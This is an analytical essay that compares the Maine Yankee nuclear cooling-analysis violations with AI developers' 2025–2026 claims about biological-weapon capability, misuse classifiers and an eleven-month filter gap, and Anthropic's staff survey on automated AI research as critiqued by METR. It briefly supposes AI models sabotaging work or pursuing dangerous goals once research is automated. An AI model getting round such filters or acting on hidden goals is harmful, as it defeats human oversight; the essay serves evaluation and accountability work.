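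NRC's *Notice of Violation* (1998) describes the main fault in the analysis, which was that no acceptable calculation covered breaks between 0.35 and 0.6 square feet. The NRC had authorised RELAP5YA for breaks of up to 0.7 square feet, the area of a round hole about 11 inches across. In the Maine Yankee model, the calculation became less stable as the break grew and stopped altogether at 0.35 square feet, or about 8 inches across. The company's large-break code could run down to 0.6 square feet, but nobody showed this until 1996, and nobody had compared its results for small breaks with experiments.

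The analysts decided they did not need one. The calculated temperature had peaked at 0.15 square feet and then fallen continually, so they concluded they had already found the worst small break. But for about 20 years the company's previous code had put the worst small break at around 0.5 square feet, in the middle of the range the new code could not reach. Duke Engineering & Services, which later bought Yankee Atomic's analysis group, told the NRC that standard practice with a new code is to run the whole range first.

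AI developers could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a developer gives a model more and more computing time on a hacking test until the test software starts to fail, then reports that scores had already levelled off. The claim may be true, but the runs needed to confirm it are missing.

### What the Inspector General found

The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency itself, issued a report in May 1996. Thompson lists nine conclusions from it, most of them about the NRC's staff. The staff had reviewed the code separately from its application to the plant, which was unusual. They did not follow up after approving it and did not know until December 1995 that the company was ignoring five of the conditions. The project manager had closed the item without the usual technical review, and none of the colleagues who received copies of the letter questioned it. The NRC had no formal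 system for tracking what companies promised. One former project manager said he avoided taking notes of conversations with the company and destroyed any he did take, so investigators had to rely on the company's records.

An NRC task group then compared RELAP5YA with the other emergency cooling methods the agency had approved. Problems had turned up in two methods, RELAP5YA and a large-break model from Siemens, which were also the only two submitted without a sample application (a worked example of the method in use). Two cases are not many, but it makes sense that reviewers who see only the code will miss mistakes in how people use it. The group also found no sign in the review files that NRC staff had checked whether any company was obeying the conditions of its approval.

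The case also raised doubts about whether the NRC could enforce such conditions. The agency told its reviewers to stop imposing them and to get commitments from the companies instead. Its lawyers then pointed out that a commitment has no legal force unless it is part of an order or a licence.

### The 1996 safety assessment

The NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, also ordered an independent safety assessment of the whole plant. According to a 2007 NRC letter, the agency kept the 25-member team independent by including three state representatives and six contractors, and by choosing the NRC members from outside the two offices that regulated the plant. The team spent about 4,000 hours on site, compared with 1,800 for the agency's usual special inspection.

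NRC's *Independent Safety Assessment of Maine Yankee Rates Operations Adequate with Significant Weaknesses* (1996) reported in October that the plant was safe enough to run at 2,440 megawatts, but that the company had not demonstrated that it could run safely at 2,700. The assessment team blamed pressure to contain costs and complacency about finding problems. Maine Yankee managers told the NRC in February 1997 that they agreed.

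Some of the worst faults were in the equipment. A cut wire would have stopped one of the emergency water pumps from starting automatically, and it had apparently been cut since 1991. An accident code can't detect a cut wire, because it calculates what happens if the pumps work as the analyst assumes. Even a perfect calculation would not have described the actual plant.

The assessment also covered Yankee Atomic's codes for accidents other than loss of coolant. *Peer Review of Maine Yankee Independent Safety Assessment Team Findings* (Wolf, 1996) gives the personal view of one of the outside experts who checked this work. Wolf rated the analysts very good to excellent "in areas which are driven by economics", such as predicting how the fuel would perform, but only satisfactory on the safety of the system as a whole. They had treated one widely used code as a black box, and errors in it had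 gone undetected. The firm had helped pay for some reactor safety experiments but had not built the lessons into its codes. Wolf also suspected that the analysts had added so many conservative assumptions that they no longer knew the realistic values. When the team pressed them, they began new comparisons with experiments, so they could evidently have done this work earlier.

### Which allegations the NRC upheld

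The NRC published its decisions on 8 October 1998, almost three years after the letter.

| Allegation or suspected breach | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The analysis did not cover all break sizes | Upheld, at the second-highest level of severity |
| The analysts misapplied a formula, which exaggerated the cooling | Upheld, at the lowest level |
| The analysts used an unapproved best-estimate model in a 1993 side calculation | Upheld, at the lowest level |
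| The company used an older code than its licence specified, and told the NRC otherwise | Upheld for one load of fuel, at the lowest level |
| The company and its analysts broke the emergency cooling rules wilfully | Rejected |
| The analysts hid heat in the containment calculation | Not among the 13 apparent violations from the investigations |

Only the side calculation used best-estimate methods. The analysts used a newer, less pessimistic standard for decay heat to estimate the effect of lower pressure in the steam generators. The NRC had approved RELAP5YA only as an Appendix K model, so this broke the rules whether or not the answer was accurate.

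The agency's own investigators had concluded on the main charge that Maine Yankee and Yankee Atomic wilfully failed to apply the code as approved (1996 report, summarised in a December 1997 NRC letter). The NRC's staff overruled the investigators. The staff accepted that the analysts had believed in good faith that they had found the worst small break, and noted that the technical report openly stated where the calculation had stopped. The NRC (1998) cleared Yankee Atomic of wilfulness in a separate letter.

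The staff were probably right that nobody was trying to conceal the gap, since the technical report stated it openly. But this disclosure did little good for more than two years. The company's summary for the regulator cited the technical report, and nobody at the NRC seems to have followed the reference until the anonymous letter arrived.

The NRC did find one case of deliberate falsehood. In 1986 the company gave the capacity of a steam valve as 5% when its staff knew it was 2.5%. The agency did not cite this as a violation, partly because it was so old.

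The analysts' conclusion about the plant proved correct. After much more work, Maine Yankee showed that large breaks had always set the plant's limits, so the missing break sizes had no effect on safety. The NRC still treated the gap as very serious because the company had run the reactor without knowing this, but it imposed no fine. The plant had been shut since December 1996, and its owners had voted in August 1997 to close it permanently instead of paying for repairs.

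### How the faults came to light

The NRC reviewed the code for six years before approving it, but that did not prevent any of this. Most of the faults lay in how the company used the code afterwards.

The duty to report errors and changes under 10 CFR 50.46 is meant to cover the period after approval, when a company may alter its model without asking first. The Inspector General found that Maine Yankee had reported neither its modifications to RELAP5YA nor its problems with the code. The 50°F trigger for a prompt report is also poorly suited to some faults, such as crashes, because a calculation that crashes gives no temperature to compare.

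The duty works only if the people who find an error report it. Companies sometimes find their own mistakes, as Westinghouse did when it discovered an error in its emergency cooling code, LOCTA. A commissioner then asked the NRC staff to investigate how such errors arise. At Maine Yankee, however, an independent study in June 1996 found that fear of retaliation discouraged workers from raising safety concerns, according to an abstract from the Portland Public Library (1996).

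The problem came to light only through an informant's letter. The NRC did not uphold the charge of deliberate deception, but the letter led inspectors to a real gap within days. It also led them to Vermont Yankee, which used a code from the same family. They found that the plant's analysis had left out a failure it should have assumed, and the NRC proposed a $50,000 penalty.

Patrick Sears, the project manager who had closed the item in 1989, later petitioned the NRC to inspect every user of such codes. He said the agency had inspected no codes before 1992, when he inspected some himself at Yankee Atomic, and that it had later told him to stop. Collins, who ruled on the petition, agreed that the NRC should inspect codes more often. But the agency wrote in its 2007 letter that routine inspections did not normally focus on them. The NRC checks changes to the codes when an owner asks to run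 a plant at higher power.

Repeating a calculation with another code or another team is a more direct check. Results from Maine Yankee's old code had already pointed to the missing break sizes, and after the order the company hired Siemens to analyse small breaks again with a different code. But careful teams can also disagree. In the 2000s the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency ran an exercise called BEMUSE, in which teams from several countries analysed the same large-break accidents with realistic methods. They first analysed LOFT experiment L2-5, where they could compare their results with measured temperatures, and then a break at a full-size plant, Zion in Illinois, for which there were no measurements. Most used random runs of the kind that underlie the 59-run rule. Their peak temperatures and the widths of their uncertainty ranges differed, largely because each team had to judge which inputs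 were uncertain and by how much.

None of these teams would have gained a power increase from a low estimate, so a difference between a company's estimate and an outsider's is weak evidence of bias on its own. But a company could also choose the most convenient of the judgements that honest analysts make, and an outsider who saw only the final figure could not tell.

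## Biological-weapons claims in system cards, 2025 to 2026

In spring 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published biology test results for a new flagship model. Their safety policies had similar thresholds, which a model reached if it could meaningfully help people with modest scientific training and few resources to make a biological weapon. OpenAI concluded that o3 was below its threshold, as did Google DeepMind for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic ruled the capability out for Claude Sonnet 4, but not for the stronger Claude Opus 4. Outsiders had to judge these conclusions from the published scores, many of which were high.

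### High scores, reassuring conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, reviewed the results in June 2025 and argued that they mostly did not support the developers' conclusions. He said the developers rarely explained why scores that looked strong should count as evidence of safety.

OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. On three of the four knowledge and troubleshooting tests for which it published results, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. On the fourth, o3 scored so high that OpenAI thought the test was nearing its ceiling. OpenAI did not explain why it placed o3 just below the threshold rather than just above it, or what result would have changed its mind.

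Google DeepMind's stated reason was that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently or completely help with the hardest steps of making a weapon. The company mentioned open-ended testing but shared only scores from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert or that even a model stronger than an expert would be safe.

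Anthropic published the most, including thresholds for many of its tests, but it mostly left out what the thresholds meant and which ones the decision depended on. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which is true but doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe. For an earlier model, Anthropic had said that one set of biology questions was too easy to rule anything out. In the Claude 4 system card, it reported that its models were below the threshold on those questions and did not mention this.

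Stein-Perlman called two of Anthropic's thresholds absurd. One came from a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) argues that this threshold may have been impossible to reach. Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the internet-only group's score. That group scored 25%, so the group using the model would have needed 125%. If scores were capped at 100%, even a perfect plan would be only a fourfold improvement, and no model could reach the threshold. The scale may have gone above 100%, but Anthropic did not publish its range.

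The other complaint was about elicitation, and the best evidence for it came from tests of AI research skills. Anthropic reported that one of its models scored 0.24 on a set of these tasks, up from 0.21 for its predecessor. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, had already measured 0.51 for the predecessor. Anthropic noted that differences in infrastructure made the scores hard to compare, but did not say how much of the gap they explained. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its own test, then recalculated the score for the same model, allowing it several attempts, and got about 0.72. Real users can usually try again, so the second figure is probably more realistic.

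These were the developers that published most. Meta reported testing Llama 4 for biological risks without giving the results.

### One score and its conclusion

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test from questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. The questions often include images, and their answers are hard to find on the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

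OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59%, but it tested the model in an easier format than the experts had. o3 had to pick a single correct answer, whereas the experts had to pick every correct answer and no wrong ones. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that SecureBio later tested o3 in the harder format, where it scored 44%, about twice the experts' average.

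OpenAI concluded that o3 had not reached its High threshold. If the test measures the danger well, a model that doubles the experts' score looks quite able to help a novice. The test may be a poor measure, because answering questions about a virus is much easier than growing one, but in that case the score gives no reason to think the model is safe. OpenAI may have had other grounds, but it published no argument connecting them to the threshold.

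The easier format also concealed progress. OpenAI's previous model, o1, had also scored 59%, so readers would have thought that virology skill had not improved. In the harder format, o1 scored 35%, nine points below o3. OpenAI can't be blamed for not using SecureBio's recommended format, which came out after the o3 system card. OpenAI named the format it had used, but only readers who knew the test well would have realised what that meant.

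Some readers who commented on Stein-Perlman's critique defended the developers. One argued that very high thresholds were reasonable because real projects require long-term memory and learning on the job, which the tests don't. On this view, a model could beat experts on a test and still be of limited use to someone building a weapon. But the same reader could not see why Anthropic would then have cleared Sonnet 4 and not Opus 4. Another asked who decides which evaluations are good enough. A third, who had used Sonnet 4 to find previously unknown software flaws, thought the developers' scores for their models' hacking ability were far too low.

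The argument about memory is a good reason to doubt that o3 was dangerous. It is also a reason to stop citing such tests as evidence either way once a model does well on them, but the developers were still citing them.

Stein-Perlman was unsure how much any of this mattered, and thought good evaluations were better than nothing but unlikely to change companies' safeguards or release decisions much in practice. That now looks too pessimistic. Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards on Opus 4 only weeks earlier because its evaluations could no longer rule out the danger, and its main competitors soon took similar steps.

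### What the biology tests measure

Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, looked at the biology evaluations of eight developers. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not disclosed whether they had run any. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

The most common tests were three public question sets, which measure rather different things. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests hazardous textbook knowledge, and many of its questions reminded Ho and Berg of a science quiz. Its makers intended it mainly for research on making models forget such knowledge. LAB-Bench tests whether a model would be a useful assistant in ordinary biology research. In one part, the model must find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could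 look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg found the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than the other two because it covers practical know-how that textbooks leave out.

By June 2025, models had largely saturated WMDP and LAB-Bench, meaning their scores were too close to the maximum for the tests to separate better models from worse ones. On most public biology tests, models had gone from scoring below experts in early 2023 to scoring clearly above them. Models could still improve substantially on the virology test, where the best score so far was o3's 43.8%. Anthropic had called that test saturated because its models had outscored the experts, but Ho and Berg thought this description was probably a mistake.

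A low score on these tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk. Ho and Berg found a high score much harder to interpret, because questions on a screen leave out much of the real work. So once models passed the tests, a developer that still wanted to conclude that its model was "below the threshold" had to rely instead on expert opinion or trials with people, and it published much less about those.

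Sceptics have two strong reasons to doubt that language models could enable an amateur to build a biological weapon. Much laboratory skill is manual and learned through practice, and an attacker also needs equipment that is expensive and hard to buy unnoticed. The published evaluations hardly addressed either problem. Ho and Berg found both objections only partly convincing, because virologists do not rank manual skill far above the other obstacles and many people already have access to a laboratory.

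A trial in a real laboratory would help, but it could overstate the risk if the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would have to obtain. It may also understate what a determined group could do in a year if it lasts a few weeks and the volunteers are only mildly interested.

Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out. They admitted that they could do little more than trust the companies' accounts of most of the unpublished tests. Comparisons between companies were also rare. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini was about as capable as Opus 4 overall, but outsiders did not know how it would have done in Anthropic's weapons-planning trial.

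### A checklist for system cards

STREAM, published in August 2025, is a reporting standard for AI evaluations. Its first version covers question-based tests of chemical and biological knowledge, and sets out what a developer should publish so that an outsider can judge the result. There are 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat that the test relates to
- how the testers built and graded it
- elicitation
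- the model's scores
- a comparison point, such as human experts
- how the developer interpreted the results

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only to human graders, some only to automatic graders, some only to tests with a human comparison, and some only to tests without one.

Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write STREAM, used it to compare the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them separately marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and gave reasons. Because time was short, one analyst did the first assessment of the Gemini report alone. All three analysts then met to settle disagreements, deciding a few by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies for comment before finalising them.

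| Report | Test | Criteria at least partially satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench (its highest count) | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test and WMDP (its highest count) | 5 of 19 |

Google DeepMind gave error margins for its virology score but no human comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic compared their models with humans but gave no error margins. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. The virology comparison favors Gemini because the experts had taken the harder format. Still, the expanded chart leaves a very different impression from Google's original, which showed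 only that Gemini 2.5 Pro was somewhat better than earlier Gemini models.

A report combining the best practices of all three would have met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partially, and eight of those fully. None of the three reports met the other seven, even partially. The most notable omissions were an example test question, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. For instance, Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without an example, a reader can't know whether the questions required facts or a workable plan.

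Failing to state what would change the conclusion is the most serious of the three problems. The engineers who calculated cladding temperatures knew before they started that 2,200°F was the limit. A developer that interprets its scores only after seeing them can always find a reason to call them acceptable, and may sincerely believe it. OpenAI set indicative thresholds in advance but kept them internal. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests without explaining how they would combine into a verdict. Reed and colleagues made the seemingly modest suggestion that developers publish an indicative list of worrying results beforehand while remaining free to revise it.

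The three reports were among the most detailed in the industry, so the average report was presumably worse. STREAM's first version does not cover trials with people or open-ended expert testing. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro depended on such testing, so even a perfect STREAM score would not have covered its main argument.

### From "it cannot" to "we cannot rule it out"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of stronger protections against misuse and theft of the model. The company called this "precautionary and provisional". Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) describes the tests behind the decision, which included the weapons-planning trial, expert testing, long virology tasks and attempts to get around the screening of DNA orders. Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified.

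OpenAI followed in July by treating its new ChatGPT agent as High in biology. Google DeepMind and xAI then acknowledged that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Within about three months, four leading developers had stopped claiming that their best models were too weak to pose a serious biological risk. They feared that the models could help extremists, since a state can hire its own experts.

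A precautionary classification demands less trust in the developer's tests, and simple arithmetic shows why. Let $c$ be the chance that the model really can help an attacker, and $f$ the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards. The danger from each attempt is then roughly

$$c \times f.$$

A developer that denies the capability usually has no special safeguards, so $f$ is close to 1 and the danger depends almost entirely on $c$. If the developer estimates $c$ at 2% and the true value is 40%, the danger is 20 times what it believes. A developer that takes the precautionary view sets $c$ to 1, so errors in its capability tests cannot make it underestimate the danger, at least for the kind of weapon the threshold covers.

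The result now depends mostly on $f$. Suppose the developer's filters miss 1% of attempts, but 10% of the traffic never passes through them. For an attempt at a random point in the system, $f$ is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01$, or 10.9%, about eleven times the developer's figure. If the attacker knows where the filters are off, $f$ rises to 100%.

The nuclear cooling rule makes the same trade, since the analyst takes the pipe break for granted and argues only about the cooling.

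### Trusting the safeguards

Anthropic's main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate AI programs that read conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that its protections met the ASL-3 standard. The public version leaves out some of the evidence, partly because publishing it could help an attacker.

In September 2026, WDBO, a Florida broadcaster, reported that Anthropic had found unnamed actors trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. The filters are meant to stop such attempts.

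Claims about filters are in one respect easier to check than claims about capabilities, because outsiders can attack a filter and a successful attack is hard to explain away. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past its filters. It also built an automated attacker and, according to Anthropic, compared it with those outsiders on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. It then declared its goal of world-class internal testing complete, ahead of schedule. That is encouraging, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged that it had met it. The blogger thezvi (2026), commenting on the August 2026 risk report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, seemed much better at finding new ways past the classifiers than Anthropic's other sources.

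Stein-Perlman reviewed the new claims later in the summer of 2025. He found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable outline of their filters and decent evidence that the filters were robust, while Google DeepMind had given almost no information. xAI reported that its model answered hardly any harmful requests, but Stein-Perlman doubted this because the model answered direct requests about making a chemical weapon. xAI may have meant its safeguards to cover less than its wording implied.

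Filters are also useless if someone steals the model and runs it without them. Anthropic claimed to be protected against organised criminals and corporate spies, but its security standard excluded many insiders with access to the relevant systems. Anthropic had added that exclusion just before the standard took effect. Google DeepMind claimed a lower level of security. Stein-Perlman believed the claim but thought that level was inadequate. OpenAI did not specify which attackers it could keep out.

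Stein-Perlman also worried that, although some companies' filters seemed adequate when they were on, outsiders could not tell whether they were always on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in Anthropic's filtering that the company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic.

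Anthropic then had one of its models search everything the users had typed. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came either from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 others. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk. It added that the discovery made it more likely that similar gaps existed, and revised its rating of the risk in February 2026 from very low to low.

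The review may well be right about the harm. The gap is troubling mainly because it undermined Anthropic's argument. For eleven months, anyone who accepted the precautionary case for Opus 4 and its successors was relying on filters that did not cover a large group of users. Attacking the public product would not have revealed the gap. As with the cut wire at Maine Yankee, finding it required inspecting the system itself. Anthropic did that, and it published the embarrassing result when it could probably have withheld it.

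Precautions also restrict legitimate users. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledged that Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model on general release, was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. When someone asked about virology, toxicology or molecular design, the system passed the request to a weaker model. The company wants biologists as customers, so it is unlikely to be exaggerating the danger for effect.

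### The next threshold

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. A CB-2 model can replace the rare experts whose skill limits the development of new weapons. As a precaution, Anthropic treats its models as having reached CB-1, but it still claims that they are below CB-2, so the problem of trusting the developer's estimate now applies to the higher threshold.

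In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The card also covers Fable, the version with safeguards for general use. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

By then Anthropic had changed the wording of the threshold. The earlier version covered a model that could "significantly help" such attackers, and the new one requires that it "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, notes that Anthropic called the change a clarification and not a substantive revision. That is hard to accept, because Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 comes very close to the old threshold, while the model falls short of the new one.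 There is a case for the new wording, since "significantly help" is vague and almost any good research tool would eventually qualify, but Anthropic made the change while its models were approaching the threshold.

Anthropic added protections against novel weapons anyway, which reduced the practical effect. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?*, a 2026 post, points out that companies now make many of their real decisions in this grey area. It proposes warning levels between the existing thresholds, each tied to an obstacle that the model removes. The blogger thezvi expects developers to act sensibly on an obviously risky model, whether or not it has crossed a threshold, and to rewrite a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed. If that is right, outsiders are relying on developers' good sense and can't hold them to a rule. According to AINews' *Anthropic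 revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, Anthropic had acknowledged when it revised its policy in February 2026 that it had trouble determining when models cross its thresholds.

Anthropic continued to treat its later models as CB-1 but not CB-2, including Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and, "with some uncertainty", Mythos 5.1. It released Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards and limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and kept the model's Critical rating for hacking, its first (*Safety overview*, 2026).

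MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, found that most of Anthropic's case for "below CB-2" depends on tests in which experts and non-experts worked with the model. In those tests, the model failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. These abilities are probably the right thing to examine now that the question sets are too easy for models, but the tests are much harder for an outsider to repeat. Anyone can run a public question set on a new model, but to check this verdict they would need comparable experts, the model without its safeguards, and some agreement on what good strategic judgement looks like.

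## Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and its survey of 16 employees

Anthropic had a similar shortage of usable tests when it assessed whether its models could automate AI research. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low", on the grounds that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, could not fully automate research in AI or other important fields.

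Anthropic's best guess was that automated research was the threat most likely to transform the world. If AI did most of the work of AI research, progress might become too fast for any method of assessing and containing its risks. Fast progress in fields such as cyberwarfare could also give one country a decisive advantage, and a model with dangerous goals could exploit the technology it had developed. The report covered this threat in about five pages, compared with about 45 on sabotage by AI models, because the argument was so short. Anthropic relied almost entirely on the claim that the model lacked the ability, whereas for biological weapons it had assumed that its models were capable and had relied on safeguards.

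### Why the automated tests no longer helped

A model would reach Anthropic's capability threshold if it could do the entire job of a remote junior researcher at the company. Anthropic had built tests that a model below this threshold should fail, and the *System card* for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that the model passed most of them. One test involved speeding up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, and 427 times faster with an experimental one. In another test, an expert had made a small training program 4 times faster, and Opus 4.6 made it 34 times faster. The model scored 0.61 on a set of scaled-down research projects, and only a score below 0.60 would have ruled out the capability.

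Opus 4.6 still failed the hardest version of a forecasting task and the complex part of a compiler-writing task. But Anthropic considered the tests saturated or nearly so, and planned to stop using most of them. Passing them did not show that the model could replace a researcher, because the tasks were well defined, while a junior researcher has to handle vague projects that last for weeks.

Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of its own staff, but it had some other evidence. It found that Opus 4.6 had failed many real research tasks that a junior researcher would have found straightforward. Its plots of model performance also suggested fairly steady progress over the past year, though Anthropic had low confidence in them.

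### Sixteen answers

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether modest improvements in scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of the models, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time Anthropic also included people who maintained its infrastructure.

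Eleven people chose the lowest answer. Three thought a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted those five because, it said, several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

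Anthropic disclosed the 11–3–2 split in the system card, but its risk report says only that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. The system card also calls the case that the model lacks the capability "more tenuous than for any previous model" and places Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone". As a precaution, Anthropic prepared the report on sabotage risks that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. The survey therefore affected the company's published estimate of the risk more than its precautions.

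The respondents' comments make the conclusion fairly plausible. Several thought the model had enough "raw power" for junior research, and it had sometimes finished a week's work in under a day with some human guidance. But it lost track of large codebases, struggled to revise its plans in response to new information, and lacked "taste", such as a sense for simple solutions.

Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would indicate that a model was above the threshold. It broadly expected such a model to receive many, across most or all areas of Anthropic's research. Anthropic could have argued that five out of 16 (31%) was still too few. That would have been a weaker claim than unanimity, but readers could have judged it for themselves.

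### METR's objections

METR spent two months reviewing this part of the risk report. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and other unpublished material, and had the right to veto publication. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published on 8 May 2026, grades each objection as minor, significant or critical, and rates none as critical.

METR rated the coarse answer options as a significant problem. If all 16 people had put the chance of automating junior researchers' work within three months at 40%, they would all have ticked the lowest box, and Anthropic would have reported a unanimous denial, even though a 40% chance is far from a very low risk. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

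METR treated the follow-ups as a minor problem. Employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. Based on what Anthropic told it, METR had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Even without pressure, the procedure would be one-sided, because Anthropic went back only to people whose answers were alarming. Correcting just those answers lowers the count of alarming ones, even if every correction is right. If two of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out.

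One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR called this a significant problem. To be accurate, Anthropic would have had to report that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one did not answer directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct the risk report, so it also wrote an updated review without this objection.

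The updated review also drops a minor complaint that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the scaffolding improvements. The word could matter a good deal, because the answer depended on how much improvement respondents were supposed to imagine. According to the system card, some felt that Opus 4.6 could already replace a junior researcher if the scaffolding and tools were powerful enough.

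METR had minor concerns about the wording of the survey too. Anthropic named ASL-4, the safety level above the one it was applying, in the survey's title, and told staff in the first line that their answers would be a main input in ruling that level in or out. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought the framing could lead staff to give lower answers, though it did not object to telling them the survey's purpose. It also considered 16 responses a small sample, and recommended that Anthropic describe how long the participants had used the model and with what access.

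The last two objections concern the argument itself, and METR rated both as significant. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, such as a comparison of how models and human experts perform in each field.

METR also objected that AI could speed up research enormously without replacing everyone who does it. If researchers spend 20% of their time choosing a direction and 80% carrying out the work, AI that makes carrying out the work ten times faster would shorten a one-year project to $0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28$ years, or a little over three months. The model might still fail the replacement test, because it could not set priorities or manage itself for a week.

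Anthropic's question included a safety margin, since a company that cannot replace its most junior researchers with AI cannot run its whole research programme without people. But that margin applies only to full automation. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic described the dangerous capability as the ability to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Its evidence on acceleration consisted mainly of the plots in which it had low confidence and the survey, in which half the respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 had at least doubled their productivity. Anthropic addressed research speed again in its August 2026 risk report.

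### What a stated range would have required

Zero yeses out of 16 leaves a wide range for the share of Anthropic's technical staff who would have said yes. If the 16 had been a random sample and 17% of the whole staff believed that Opus 4.6 met the threshold, there would still be a 5% chance that all 16 would say no, since $0.83^{16} \approx 0.05$. The survey could therefore show with 95% confidence only that the share was below about 17%. The first answers, five yeses out of 16, give a 95% range of roughly 11% to 59%. To show that the share was below 5%, Anthropic would have needed 59 people who all said no, by the same arithmetic as the nuclear industry's 59-run rule.

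The risk also depends on the chance that the model can do the job, which is different from the share of staff who say yes. Suppose eleven people put this chance at 5% and the other five put it at 60%, and people say yes only if their figure is above 50%. The average is 22%, and the median is 5%. If the five then lower their figure to 45%, the average falls to 17.5%, but the published count falls from five out of 16 to none.

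The survey lacked several things needed to produce a best estimate with a stated uncertainty. Anthropic would have had to ask employees for percentages and decide, before seeing the answers, how to combine them and what result would be too high. It would also have had to widen the estimate's range to account for how badly people forecast such things. Because the question covered only three months, Anthropic could then have checked the forecasts in May and learned how far to trust the next survey.

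### The right answer on other evidence

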